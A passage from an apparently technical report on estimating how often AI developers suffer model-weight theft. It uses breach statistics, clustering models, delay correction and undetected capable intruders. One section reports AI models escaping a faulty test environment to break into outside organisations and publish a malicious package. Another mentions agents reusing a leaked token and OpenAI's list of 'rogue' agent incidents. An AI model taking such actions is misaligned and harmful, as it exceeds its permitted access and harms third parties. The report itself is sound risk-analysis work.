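This is the same formula that gave the chance of a clean record under a gamma prior, with k in place of a, but here the rate itself varies and would keep varying however much the analyst learned. A prior's spread describes the analyst's uncertainty about one fixed rate, and that uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate.

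#### Evidence from US data breaches

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, fitted several distributions to the daily number of publicly reported US data breaches, using 2,253 breaches from 2005 to September 2015. A negative binomial distribution fitted very well (p = 0.99), while a Poisson fitted very poorly (p = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰). The negative binomial also fitted when they separated malicious breaches from accidental ones.

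They suggest that the extra variation arises because organisations and attackers have different rates. That can't be the whole explanation, because independent Poisson counts with different fixed rates still add up to a Poisson total. The overall rate must change from day to day, or breaches must arrive together.

The overdispersion in breach counts may come from the working week. The dataset records when each breach became public, and Edwards and colleagues note that firms may time their announcements to limit publicity. If no firm announced breaches at weekends, that alone would produce roughly the overdispersion of a negative binomial with k = 2.5. Their fitted values appear to be 1.9 for malicious breaches and 0.9 for accidental ones, so the working week could account for much of the overdispersion. The study is strong evidence against a constant Poisson rate of announcements, but much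 weaker evidence that the intrusions themselves cluster.

A trend in breach frequency can also look like overdispersion. Edwards and colleagues found no change in frequency over the decade, but *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) found that hacking breaches were becoming more frequent. Later data are even more uneven. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) used a negative binomial to model 859 US incidents over six years. Only 5 breaches both occurred and became public in January 2022, compared with 155 in December. A jump that large could come from one shared cause or from the way the database assigns dates.

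#### The largest breaches

Edwards and colleagues found that a Poisson model was adequate for breaches of at least 500,000 records, but they point out that breaches this large may be too rare to tell the two models apart. The finding therefore may not show that extreme events, such as a theft of model weights, are independent.

There were 93 large malicious breaches and 121 large accidental ones in about 3,900 days. If k were the same as for all breaches, the variance would exceed the mean by only about 1% for the malicious group and 3% for the accidental one. Chance alone moves an estimate of the ratio of variance to mean by about 2%, so the Poisson result gives little reason to treat thefts of weights as independent.

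The study also reports that a 62% rise in breaches from one year to the next occurred 14% of the time in its simulations. This is hard to reconcile with its own fitted counts, which imply about 206 breaches a year with a standard deviation of about 16 if each day is a separate draw. A 62% rise would mean 128 more breaches, and a swing that large requires a shared factor that lasts for months.

### Campaigns with several victims

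The compound Poisson model describes campaigns directly. Campaigns arrive at random at a rate of ν a year, and each has a random number of victims, M. If E means the average, the yearly number of victims has

mean = ν E[M]

variance = ν E[M²]

Suppose the expected number of victims among six developers is again 0.3 a year. If every campaign has one victim, the variance is 0.3 and the chance of at least one victim in a year is 25.9%. If every campaign has three victims, there are on average only 0.1 campaigns a year. The variance triples to 0.9, and the chance of at least one victim falls to 9.5%.

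Total counts can't always distinguish this compound Poisson model from one with a varying rate. If the number of victims per campaign follows a logarithmic distribution, the total follows a negative binomial distribution, which a varying rate can also produce. To tell the two mechanisms apart, an analyst needs records that link victims to campaigns.

### When one attack leads to another

In a self-exciting model, or Hawkes process, every event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

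λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ m exp(−δ(t − Tᵢ))

The sum runs over all earlier events, at times Tᵢ. λ₀ is the base rate, m is the jump in the rate after each event, and δ sets how quickly the jump fades. Each event directly triggers m/δ others on average. If that ratio is below 1, the long-run rate is λ₀/(1 − m/δ). If it is 1 or more, events multiply without limit.

*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) fitted this model to 2,528 attacks from 2021 in Hackmageddon, a public list of notable cyberattacks. The base rate was 2.7 attacks a day and the ratio was 0.61, which gives a long-run rate of 6.9 a day. Under this model, earlier attacks triggered 61% of attacks.

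They then added newly published software flaws as an outside influence on the rate of attacks. With the largest database of flaws, the ratio fell to 0.36, so much of what had looked like contagion between attacks was probably a common response to new flaws. They also simulated data with a true ratio of 0.71. A model that ignored outside events estimated 1.04, which would mean that attacks multiply without limit, while one that included them estimated 0.69.

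Another type of model is the Cox process, whose rate varies randomly but isn't affected by past events. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) explains that Cox processes capture common factors, while Hawkes processes capture feedback between incidents. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) cites evidence that Hawkes models describe US data breaches more realistically than Poisson models do. But it is easy to outperform a Poisson model with a constant rate, and doing so doesn't show that attacks trigger one another.

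Even the lower ratio of 0.36 is open to doubt. In the first fit, the effect of an attack halves about every 11 hours, but Hackmageddon lists attacks only by date. Boumezoued and colleagues also point to a 91% correlation between the numbers of attacks in successive months, but annual attacks doubled between 2018 and 2022, and a rising trend produces such a correlation without contagion. Their data are better evidence that single attacks reach widely than of contagion, since about 20% of the listed attacks hit several industries at once.

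One intrusion can lead to another. The TanStack code, for example, used one victim's access to infect the next. OpenAI (2026) describes a less clear case from a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which one of OpenAI's models reused an access token that another developer's AI agent had left in public view.

### What a clean record shows under dependence

With no thefts in 24 developer-years, the Poisson model gives an upper bound of 0.125 thefts per developer-year. Now suppose that one random factor applies to all six developers for all four years, so that the total count is negative binomial with k = 1. The expected total is 24λ, and the bound is the rate at which a clean record has a 5% chance:

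1/(1 + 24λ) = 0.05

24λ = 19

λ = 0.79

The bound is more than six times as high, although the record is the same. The bound depends on how widely the developers share the random factor, as the next table shows for factors with k = 1.

| Where the random factor applies | Upper bound on the mean rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere (Poisson) | 0.125 |
| Separately to each developer-year | 0.13 |
| Separately to each developer, for all four years | 0.16 |
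| To all six developers, but afresh each year | 0.19 |
| To all six developers, for all four years | 0.79 |

Overdispersion therefore does little harm to the bound when it comes from many separate sources. It does serious harm when a single draw of a shared factor affects all 24 developer-years, because the data then contain only one observation of that factor. With k = 0.5 in the last row, the bound would be 8.3 thefts per developer-year, which is too high to be useful.

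The bound of 0.79 applies to the long-run mean rate, averaged over good and bad periods. The rate during these four years still has a bound of 0.125, because the count is Poisson once the factor is fixed. A planner can use 0.125 if they expect next year to resemble the last four, but needs 0.79 if they suspect the period was unusually quiet, perhaps because governments had not yet made model weights a priority.

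Campaigns that steal from several developers also weaken the bound for each one. A clean record limits the rate of campaigns against the group to 3/4, or 0.75, a year. If each campaign steals from an average of M of the six developers, the bound for one developer is 0.125 × M per year. If every campaign steals from all six, that bound is 0.75, an annual probability of 52.7%. The bound for at least one theft in the group is 52.7% whatever M is, so M matters to a planner at one company but not to a government concerned with the whole group.

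The same adjustment applies to best estimates. With a Jeffreys prior on the rate of campaigns, one developer's annual probability is 2.0% if each campaign has a single victim and 10.6% if each hits all six developers. For a self-exciting process, M is the average size of a chain of thefts, 1/(1 − m/δ). The Hackmageddon data give m/δ ratios of 0.36 and 0.61, which would raise the bound to 0.20 and 0.32, though nobody knows whether thefts of weights would spread like ordinary attacks.

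We can't determine k or M from the record, because a count of zero is compatible with any value of either. As far as anyone has disclosed, the three known break-ins by hostile outsiders each reached only one of the six developers. This is weak evidence, but it makes an average near six developers per break-in seem unlikely. An M of 1.5 gives a bound of about 0.19, which seems a more sensible working figure than 0.125 or 0.79.

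### Counting campaigns and counting victims

A series of accidents in 2026 shows how much the choice of unit matters. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all broke into outside organisations while Irregular, a security testing company, was running or hosting tests of their hacking abilities. A configuration error had left Irregular's test environment connected to the internet. None of this counts as a compromise of a frontier developer, but an analyst would face the same choice of unit if a shared supplier lost model weights.

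| What the analyst counts | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Faulty test environments | 1 |
| Developers whose models broke out | 3 |
| Outside organisations broken into | 3 to 5 |
| Test runs involved, at Anthropic alone | 6 |
| Computers that ran a malicious package published by Claude | 15 |

The last two figures come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes break-ins at three organisations. OpenAI and Meta each add one, but there may be overlap, because Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a fictional target that happened to share its name with a real website, possibly the same one.

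Incident databases do not resolve this. The OECD's AI incident monitor has separate entries for *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), and a third, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), that covers all three developers. Counting these entries would give three events with one cause and include two of the developers twice.

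The disclosure dates are misleading too. OpenAI's July disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident. Meta confirmed its case on 6 August (Osmonbekov 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). The disclosures came within about two weeks, but Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April. One discovery had prompted people to look for others, and anyone fitting a model to the publication dates could mistake this for contagion between the incidents.

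Wheatley and colleagues note that an analyst can treat a breach at a common vendor as one event or as a set of dependent events at its clients, and they consider the second description richer. This is true only if the analyst records which clients were breached through the same vendor. Otherwise, the analyst will treat six thefts through one vendor as independent, and the confidence interval for the rate will be far too narrow.

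Campaigns are the unit to count when estimating how often attacks begin or applying any formula that assumes independent events, while victims are the unit for estimating one developer's risk or the total harm. The running example counts one event for each developer that loses weights, so its records should also identify the campaign behind each event.

An analyst can then report the campaign rate, ν, and M, the average number of victims per campaign among the n developers. The rate for one developer is νM/n. For example, 0.1 campaigns a year with an average of three victims among six developers gives a 9.5% chance a year that at least one developer loses its weights and a 4.9% chance for any given developer. If the average were 1.5 victims, the chance of at least one loss would still be 9.5%, but each developer's chance would fall to 2.5%.

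## How many recent intrusions have not been found yet?

Counts of both campaigns and victims are probably least complete for recent years, because older intrusions have had more time to become known. A year without known thefts is therefore weaker evidence of safety if it ended last month than if it ended three years ago.

The copying at Google, which began in 2022, took 22 months to become public, and the 2023 breach of OpenAI's forum took more than a year. The known cases from 2026 all came out within about three months, so disclosure may have become faster. But if there was another intrusion at a developer in 2026 and it took as long to become public as the forum breach, nobody outside the company would know about it yet.

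### Three intrusions on a timeline

Suppose an analyst closes a public dataset at the end of December 2026, after three intruders have got into AI developers.

| Intrusion | Intruder gets in | Developer detects it | Public learns of it | Total delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | March 2023 | April 2023 | June 2023 | 3 months |
| B | March 2026 | October 2026 | February 2027 | 11 months |
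| C | September 2026 | March 2027 | May 2027 | 8 months |

The dataset contains only A, and the analyst has no way of knowing that the other two are missing. Statisticians call this right truncation.

For the developer's own staff, who found B in October, the case is right-censored. At the end of December they know that it has gone at least nine months without becoming public, but not how long it will take. A censored case is still useful because it shows that some delays are longer than nine months, whereas a truncated case gives the analyst no information.

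The analyst would conclude that intrusions take three months on average to become public, although the true average is over seven months. A larger sample would have the same bias, because an intrusion from September 2026 can be in the dataset only if it became public within four months, so recent cases make delays look shorter than they are. Suppose every hidden intrusion has the same chance of becoming public each day, and half become public within 122 days. The average delay is then 176 days, but the average for known intrusions from the past year would be only 86 days.

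### Dwell time and reporting delay

Reporting delay is the time between an intruder's entry and public disclosure. It includes dwell time, which runs from entry to detection, and the time the victim then takes to tell anyone, which can be long. Wheatley and colleagues give Uber as an example of slow disclosure. Somebody stole 57 million identities from the company in October 2016, and the public learned of it in November 2017.

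Xu and Nguyen (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, separated the two parts in 2,123 breach reports that organisations filed with California's attorney general from 2012 to 2020.

| Period | Median | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach to identification | 20 days | 102 days |
| Identification to notification | 44 days | 62 days |
| Breach to notification | 102 days | 190 days |

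The first two medians don't add up to the third because medians generally don't add, and because 37% of the reports lacked the dates needed to calculate the time to identification, compared with 11% for the whole delay. The averages are much higher than the medians because a few cases took years, the longest 3,222 days (nearly nine years).

California's law applies only to personal data, so a theft of model weights could take much longer to become public.

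Harms that happen in public become known far sooner than intrusions do. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) looks at incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Since 2021, the median delay before such an incident reached the database has been one day. An analyst who used that delay for intrusions would make almost no correction for those not yet found.

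The best-known figures on how long spies go undetected come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives a median dwell time of 14 days across Mandiant's 2025 investigations but 122 days for espionage. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) adds that dwell time averaged 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a back door that intruders install on network equipment where ordinary security software can't run.

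The 14-day median is a poor guide to the theft of weights, partly because many criminals announce themselves, while a spy who has copied a model has no reason to. In 2024, the median was only five days when the attackers told the victim, typically in a ransom note, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025).

Even the 122-day figure is probably too low. It covers only detected intrusions among one company's clients, so it leaves out any spy who was still hidden at the end of 2025, just as the analyst's dataset leaves out intrusion C. Mandiant also notes that the standard 90 days of activity logs are too short to show how the longest intrusions began, so investigators may date the entry too late.

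### Correcting the count

Let F(a) be the share of intrusions that become public within a time a of the intruder's entry. The correction for events of age a is

estimated number of events = known events / F(a)

If five intrusions from one month are public so far, and a quarter of intrusions normally become public in that much time, the estimate for the month is 20. Statisticians call this nowcasting, because it estimates what has already happened rather than what will happen. Insurers have long estimated "incurred but not reported" claims in the same way.

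The difficulty is estimating F from delays that look too short. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, use an algorithm that starts with the longest delays and works towards the shortest. For each delay d, it calculates

f(d) = known events with delay d / estimated number of events aged d or more

Here f(d) is the share of events with a delay of exactly d. The denominator is the sum, over every age a from d upwards, of the number of known events of that age divided by F(a).

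Suppose 100 intrusions happen every year. Fifty become public the same year, 30 the next year and 20 the year after that.

| Year of intrusion | Public in the same year | Public one year later | Public two years later | Known by the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| 2025 | 50 | 30 | Not yet | 80 |
| 2026 | 50 | Not yet | Not yet | 50 |

The number of known intrusions per year falls by half over the three years, although nothing has changed. Of the 230 known intrusions, 65% became known in the year they happened, but the true share among all intrusions is 50%.

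Only the 2024 intrusions are old enough to show a two-year delay. Twenty of those 100 had one, so f(2) is 0.2 and the share that comes out within one year, F(1), is 0.8. Dividing the 80 known intrusions from 2025 by 0.8 gives 100, so 2024 and 2025 together had 200 intrusions. Sixty of those came out a year after they happened, so f(1) is 0.3 and F(0) is 0.5. Dividing the 50 known intrusions from 2026 by 0.5 gives 100, which is correct.

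The algorithm assumes that every 2024 intrusion is public by now and that delays follow the same pattern each year. If the second assumption held but another 25 intrusions from 2024 were still hidden, every corrected count would be a fifth too low.

#### Does the correction work on real data?

Sangari and Dallal applied the algorithm to US cyber events up to the end of 2018, merged from several databases. Delays had changed over time, so they repeated the calculation for a series of two-year windows. They then fitted a curve with two parts, one for events that victims discovered almost immediately and one for events that took longer to discover and disclose. They estimated that 8% to 18% of events belonged to the first group. The average delay in that group rose from under 60 days before 2016 to about 140 days in early 2018, so "almost immediately" describes the later events less well.

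The method was tested by predicting how much the counts would grow over the following year. Predictions made at the end of 2017 were accurate for older months but too low for recent ones. Predictions made a year later were mostly too high, though close for the most recent months. Since the errors went in both directions, an analyst can't fix them by scaling every estimate up or down.

The Bayesian model that Xu and colleagues fitted to US breaches allows the pattern of delays to change from month to month. In their data, only 5 of the breaches from January 2022 became public that month, but 91 had become public by December. At the end of the year, 75 breaches from February 2022 were known, and the model correctly predicted that the count would end up at 77. Its average error was 2.3 breaches, compared with 14.4 for the chain ladder, a standard insurance method that assumes a fixed pattern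 of delays.

The model's error is larger when measured only on the breaches that were still hidden. Xu and colleagues report their totals for 2022 as costs, at $4.35 million per breach, which can be converted back to numbers of breaches. The prediction for the whole year was 2.4% too high, but most of those breaches were already public when it was made. The model predicted that 413 more would come out and 372 did, so it was 11% too high, which is still a good result. However, the same totals imply about 1,309 known breaches in 2022 alone, which can't be reconciled with a dataset of 859 breaches over six years.

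They also dropped every breach that took more than a year to become public. This makes the prediction easier and would exclude a case like the OpenAI forum breach. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found that at least 80% of the breaches reported to the attorneys general of eight US states were reported within a year, so the one-year limit could leave out up to a fifth.

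#### When delays change

Avanzi and colleagues mainly found that reporting has slowed. The share of breaches that organisations reported in the quarter they happened fell from over 30% in 2017 to under 15% in 2021. An analyst who kept using the old share would divide the number of reported breaches by 0.30 instead of 0.15 and estimate half the true number. In early 2012, 65% of large Californian breaches were reported within two quarters, but by late 2021 it took three quarters to reach that share. Most states' data lacked discovery dates, so it is unclear whether victims had become slower to detect breaches or to disclose them.

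They also found that larger breaches take longer to report, but Wheatley and colleagues found no relationship between size and delay in older data. So it is unclear whether an especially damaging theft would become public earlier or later than an ordinary one.

The corrected state data show breaches becoming more frequent after 2020, though they would seem to become less frequent without the correction. The number of known incidents in the Cyentia Institute's 2025 study similarly dropped in the last quarter of 2024, but Cyentia concluded that the drop was "not real". It checked Feedly, a service that collects reports of current cyberattacks, and found more than 3,500 incidents in that quarter, compared with about 3,000 in a typical quarter of 2024 in Cyentia's own data.

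That conclusion is probably right, but Feedly's figure doesn't measure how many incidents were missing. The median loss in Feedly's 2024 incidents was $28.5 million, 30 times the median in Cyentia's data for that year, so the two sources seem to cover different kinds of incident. Counting the same quarter's incidents again in the same database a year later would be a better test.

### Effective exposure

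Dividing by F leaves a count of zero unchanged, so when no thefts of weights are known, an analyst has to correct the exposure instead.

This relies on a property of the Poisson model called thinning, which Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025), in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*, also use. If thefts follow a Poisson model with mean λ, and each has an independent probability F of being public by now, then the public thefts also follow a Poisson model, with mean λF. The chance of a clean record is therefore

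exp(−λ × effective exposure)

where the effective exposure is the sum of F(a) over all the time that developers were under observation. Like the other methods here, this assumes that every theft comes out eventually, so it makes no allowance for thefts that nobody ever finds.

For the running example, take Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage and treat detection as if it immediately made the theft public. If a hidden theft has the same chance of coming out each day, delays are exponential and

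F(a) = 1 − 2^(−a/122)

with a in days. Averaging F over each calendar year gives the following results for the six developers.

| Year | Developer-years | Average F | Effective developer-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 6 | 0.999 | 5.99 |
| 2024 | 6 | 0.993 | 5.96 |
| 2025 | 6 | 0.947 | 5.68 |
| 2026 | 6 | 0.578 | 3.47 |
| All four years | 24 | 0.879 | 21.1 |

The 24 developer-years shrink to 21.1, which raises the upper bound from 0.125 (3.00/24) to 0.142 (3.00/21.1) thefts per developer-year. With the Jeffreys prior, the annual probability of a theft at one developer rises from 2.0% to 2.3%.

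The correction matters much more to an analyst who uses only the latest year. Correcting a 2026 count means dividing it by 0.58, so three known events would become 5.2. With no known thefts, the bound from that year alone rises from 0.50 to 0.86.

#### A longer-tailed delay

When delays are short compared with the four years of observation, each developer's exposure shrinks by roughly the average delay, which here is 176 days, or 0.48 years. Mandiant publishes the median delay for espionage, but the average can be far higher if a few intruders stay hidden for years.

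A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a normal distribution, allows for this. Mandiant's 2024 cases had a median dwell time of 11 days, and 7.5% lasted more than a year. A lognormal with a standard deviation of 2.43 on the log scale matches both figures. With that distribution, 43% of cases would end within a week, close to the actual 45%.

Applying the same spread to a median of 122 days gives an average delay of 6.4 years, and 15% of thefts would still be hidden after four years. The effective exposure falls to 17.3 developer-years and the bound rises to 0.174. The divisor for the latest year falls only from 0.58 to 0.52, because a long-tailed distribution also includes many very short delays. Nearly all of the extra loss of exposure comes from 2023 to 2025, which looked almost complete under the exponential model. This spread may be too wide, since it comes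 from a mixture of ransomware and espionage, but nobody has published a better one for espionage alone.

The next table adds three assumptions. One extends the dwell time by California's average of 62 days from identification to notification, treating both periods as exponentially distributed. Another uses BRICKSTORM's average dwell time. The last assumes that every developer keeps a theft secret for 15 months after detecting it, the time between OpenAI telling its staff about the forum breach and the press reporting it.

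| Delay before a theft becomes public | Effective developer-years | Upper bound on the rate | Divisor for the latest year | Annual probability, Jeffreys prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24 | 0.125 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Exponential, median 122 days | 21.1 | 0.142 | 0.58 | 2.3% |
| The same, plus an average of 62 days to disclose | 20.1 | 0.149 | 0.44 | 2.4% |
| Exponential, average 393 days | 17.7 | 0.169 | 0.35 | 2.7% |
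| Lognormal, median 122 days | 17.3 | 0.174 | 0.52 | 2.8% |
| Exponential, median 122 days, plus 15 months of secrecy | 13.6 | 0.220 | 0 | 3.5% |

In the last row, no theft from 2026 could be public yet, so that year provides no evidence, and no formula can correct its count.

Most of these delays change the annual probability by less than one percentage point, which is less than switching between the Jeffreys and uniform priors changes it. Secrecy after detection could matter more than slow detection, but it is harder to estimate because there is only one example of a break-in by an outsider being kept secret for a long time.

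#### If the rate is rising

The table assumes a constant rate. If thefts are becoming more frequent, more of them are recent and a larger share is still hidden. If the rate doubles every year, as in the earlier example, and here rises from 0.02 thefts per developer in 2023 to 0.16 in 2026, the expected total for the six developers over the four years is 1.8 thefts. With exponential delays and a 122-day median, 24% of those thefts would still be hidden at the end of 2026, compared with 12% under a constant rate. The chance that no theft was publicly known would be 25%, while the chance that no theft had happened would be 17%.

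## What if the most capable intruders are the hardest to detect?

The corrections for delay assume that every theft eventually becomes public. Some never will, and those are unlikely to be a random selection, because an intruder good enough to steal weights from a well-guarded developer is probably also good at hiding. Statisticians call this informative censoring, which means that whether a case goes missing depends on what the analyst wants to measure. In a drug trial, for example, if the sickest patients stop coming to appointments, the drug looks better than it is.

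*Information Security*, a 1996 report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, on attacks against the Department of Defense, described professional thieves and spies who break in, copy data and leave without doing damage. They often go undetected, it said, because their tools are so sophisticated. According to Kutscher, the back doors that spies now install on network equipment survive reboots and leave investigators few traces.

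### The record reveals only a product

Let q be the detection probability, the chance that anyone ever finds a theft and makes it public. If every theft has the same independent chance q, thinning applies again, and known thefts follow a Poisson model with rate λq. A theft rate of 0.2 with q = 0.1 therefore gives the same rate of known thefts as a theft rate of 0.02 with q = 1, namely 0.02 per developer-year. Over the 21.1 effective developer-years that remain after correcting for a 122-day median delay, both give a 66% chance of no known thefts. We therefore cannot tell from a record with no known thefts which theft rate is right, although the two rates imply annual theft probabilities of 18.1% and 2.0% per developer.

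Waiting for more data doesn't correct the underestimate. Suppose the true rate is 0.2, q is 0.1, and an analyst follows six developers for a century. The expected number of known thefts in those 600 developer-years is 12. If exactly 12 are known, the analyst would estimate a rate of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.035. That estimate is fairly precise, but it is a tenth of the true rate. Waiting can also make the problem worse, because companies delete old logs.

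A change in q can also look like a change in λ. If better monitoring raises q from 0.1 to 0.2, the number of known thefts doubles even though thieves are no more active. Something similar may be happening with the incidents caused by OpenAI's own agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers a list that had reached 19 cases by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. It has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so it will probably catch a larger share of future incidents, and its count could rise even if its agents behave better.

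### A good fit is not evidence of independence

Without further assumptions, an analyst can't determine from even a detailed record of delays whether the hidden cases differ from the known ones. Tsiatis (1975) proved this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*.

He considered animals exposed to several causes of death. Each animal has a potential survival time for each cause, which is the age at which it would die if that were the only cause. Researchers see only the shortest of these times and the cause it belongs to. For intrusions, the two competing "causes" could be discovery and the loss of evidence, for example because the logs have expired. The analyst sees how long discovery took when it came first, but wants to know how long it would take if evidence were never lost.

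The usual method assumes that the time until a case is discovered is independent of the time until its trail goes cold. Tsiatis showed that for any data, some model with independent times fits exactly. The analyst can build this model by taking the rate at which investigators discover still-open cases at each age and assuming that the same rate would have applied to cases whose trails had already gone cold. A close fit therefore can't confirm independence, although researchers had often treated it as reassuring.

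His worked example suits skilled intruders well. Measuring time in months, let the chance that discovery takes longer than s and the trail lasts longer than t be

exp(−0.1s − 0.2t − 0.02st)

The last term makes the two times dependent, so intrusions that take longer to discover tend to have trails that go cold sooner. The table gives the share of intrusions that would still be undiscovered if no trail ever went cold.

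| Months since entry | True share undiscovered | Share calculated by assuming independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 0.25% |

Both columns fit exactly the same data. Tsiatis also plotted a case with 0.1 in place of 0.02, which makes the gap look far bigger. That case is impossible, because it would give a probability of about −5% that both times are under one month, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.

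The problem is worse for stolen weights than in the theorem. The data include an age and a cause of death for every animal, but an intrusion that investigators fail to trace never enters a public dataset.

*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which measured characteristics of the cases can be used to overcome the problem. For example, an analyst might record how much logging each victim had and assume that each extra month of logs multiplies the rate of discovery by a fixed factor. This requires many cases, including unsolved ones, and no thefts of model weights are known.

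### Two classes of intruder

A single q hides the fact that some thieves are much easier to catch than others. A simple model has two classes, ordinary and highly capable, with rates λₒ and λ꜀ and detection probabilities qₒ and q꜀. The rate of known thefts is

λₒqₒ + λ꜀q꜀

Suppose, for illustration, that qₒ = 0.9 and q꜀ = 0.1. With no known thefts in 21.1 effective developer-years, the 95% upper bound on this sum is 0.142. The next table gives the highest rate consistent with this bound for each class if the other class steals nothing. It also gives the rates for ten times as many effective developer-years with no known thefts, which six developers would take about 35 years to accumulate.

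| Effective developer-years with no known theft | Ordinary, q = 0.9 | Highly capable, q = 0.1 | Highly capable, q = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21.1 | 0.16 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 211 | 0.016 | 0.14 | 1.4 |

The longer record rules out ordinary thefts happening more than about once every 63 years at each developer. But if capable intruders have a 1% chance of ever being found, the same record is consistent with them stealing from each developer more than once a year.

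A Bayesian version gives each class the middle planner's prior, Gamma(1/2, 10), which has a mean of 0.05. After 21.1 clean developer-years, the estimated rate of ordinary thefts falls to 0.017, while the rate for capable intruders (q = 0.1) falls only to 0.041. Capable intruders then account for 71% of expected thefts, up from half, and after 211 clean developer-years they would account for 87%. A planner who relaxes defences after a quiet decade should at least keep those aimed at governments.

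A few known thefts would also not show how common the capable class is. If each class stole at a rate of 0.05, ordinary thieves would commit half of all thefts but 90% of the known ones.

Some evidence suggests that q꜀ is above zero. In one of the known break-ins, Russian state hackers infiltrated Microsoft's email systems, and Microsoft found them. But we don't know how many similar intrusions went unnoticed, so this one detection is little help in choosing between 0.1 and 0.5.

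### Trying several values of q

The simplest response is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation for a range of values of q and reports all the results. Multiplying the effective exposure by q gives the amount of evidence that remains. This assumes that the delays for thefts that do come out do not depend on q, and that q was the same for all six developers throughout.

| q | Remaining developer-years | Upper bound on the rate | Annual probability, Jeffreys prior | Annual probability, Gamma(1/2, 10) prior |
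| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21.1 | 0.14 | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 10.6 | 0.28 | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.71 | 10.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.42 | 17.6% | 3.9% |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 3.55 | 32.3% | 4.3% |

With the Jeffreys prior, lowering q from 1 to 0.2 raises the annual probability more than fourfold, a bigger change than any of the delay models produced. The upper bound of 0.71 at q = 0.2 corresponds to an annual probability of 51%.

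Readers should not take the Jeffreys figures at the bottom of the table literally. As q approaches zero, the annual probability in that column approaches 100%, even though a record in which no theft could be detected is no evidence that thefts are common. The figures are high because the prior puts unlimited weight on high rates, which only data can rule out. With the Gamma(1/2, 10) prior, the probability instead returns to 4.7%, the planner's estimate before seeing any data. That is more sensible, but at low q the result is little more than the planner's opinion. An analyst who expects detection to be poor should use a proper prior and explain where it came from.

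### Bounds that do not require a value for q

The economist Charles Manski developed a more cautious approach, in which the analyst works out what the data imply while assuming as little as possible about the missing part. In the running example, any developer-year without a known theft might contain a hidden one. With no assumption about hidden thefts, the share of the 24 developer-years that included a theft could be anything from 0% to 100%.

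Further information narrows this range. If investigators examined 12 of the developer-years, found no theft in them and missed nothing, the share must lie between 0% and 50%, however skilled the thieves were. An analyst can also assume a minimum for q instead of an exact value. If known thefts occurred at a long-run rate of 0.02 and q were at least 0.2, the true rate would be between 0.02 and 0.10.

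These bounds reflect how little we can conclude from the record, and two people who disagree about q can both accept them. But they are often too wide to show whether a $20 million security programme is worth buying. They also cover only the years that investigators observed, so using them for next year requires the further assumption that next year will be similar.

### Models of under-reported counts

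Statisticians also have regression models for counts that are known to be incomplete. In these models, the known count follows a Poisson distribution with mean λqT, and λ and q each have their own equation. The equation for λ might include the value of a developer's AI models, and the equation for q might include the size of its monitoring team.

To separate the rate of theft from the rate of detection, the analyst usually needs a characteristic that affects detection but not theft, or a group of firms where somebody has checked every case. Monitoring is a doubtful choice of characteristic, because a bigger security team probably stops some thefts as well as finding more of them. When the count is zero at every firm, the regression can't separate the two rates, and the only option left is a prior on q.

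For example, an analyst might give equal prior weight to q = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and use Gamma(1/2, 10) for the rate. The chance of a clean record is 91% if q is 0.1, 70% if it is 0.5 and 59% if it is 0.9. The weights therefore become 41%, 32% and 27%, and the annual probability of theft is 2.8%. The clean record lowers the estimated rate of theft, but it also makes poor detection somewhat more likely, because poor detection could also explain the lack of known thefts.

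### Evidence from penetration tests

Outside evidence on q would improve all these methods. One source is penetration tests, in which an organisation hires or assigns people to break into its own systems. The testers know about every successful entry, so they can calculate the share that the defenders noticed.

According to the GAO report, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) attacked the Defense Department's own computers 38,000 times over the internet between 1992 and early 1996, and got in about 24,700 times (65%). The target organisations detected 988 of these entries (4%) and reported 267 of those, or 1.1% of all entries.

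GAO says that about 1 in 150 successful attacks drew an active response, but 267 out of 24,700 is about 1 in 93. The published figure roughly matches the rate for all 38,000 attacks, including the ones that failed.

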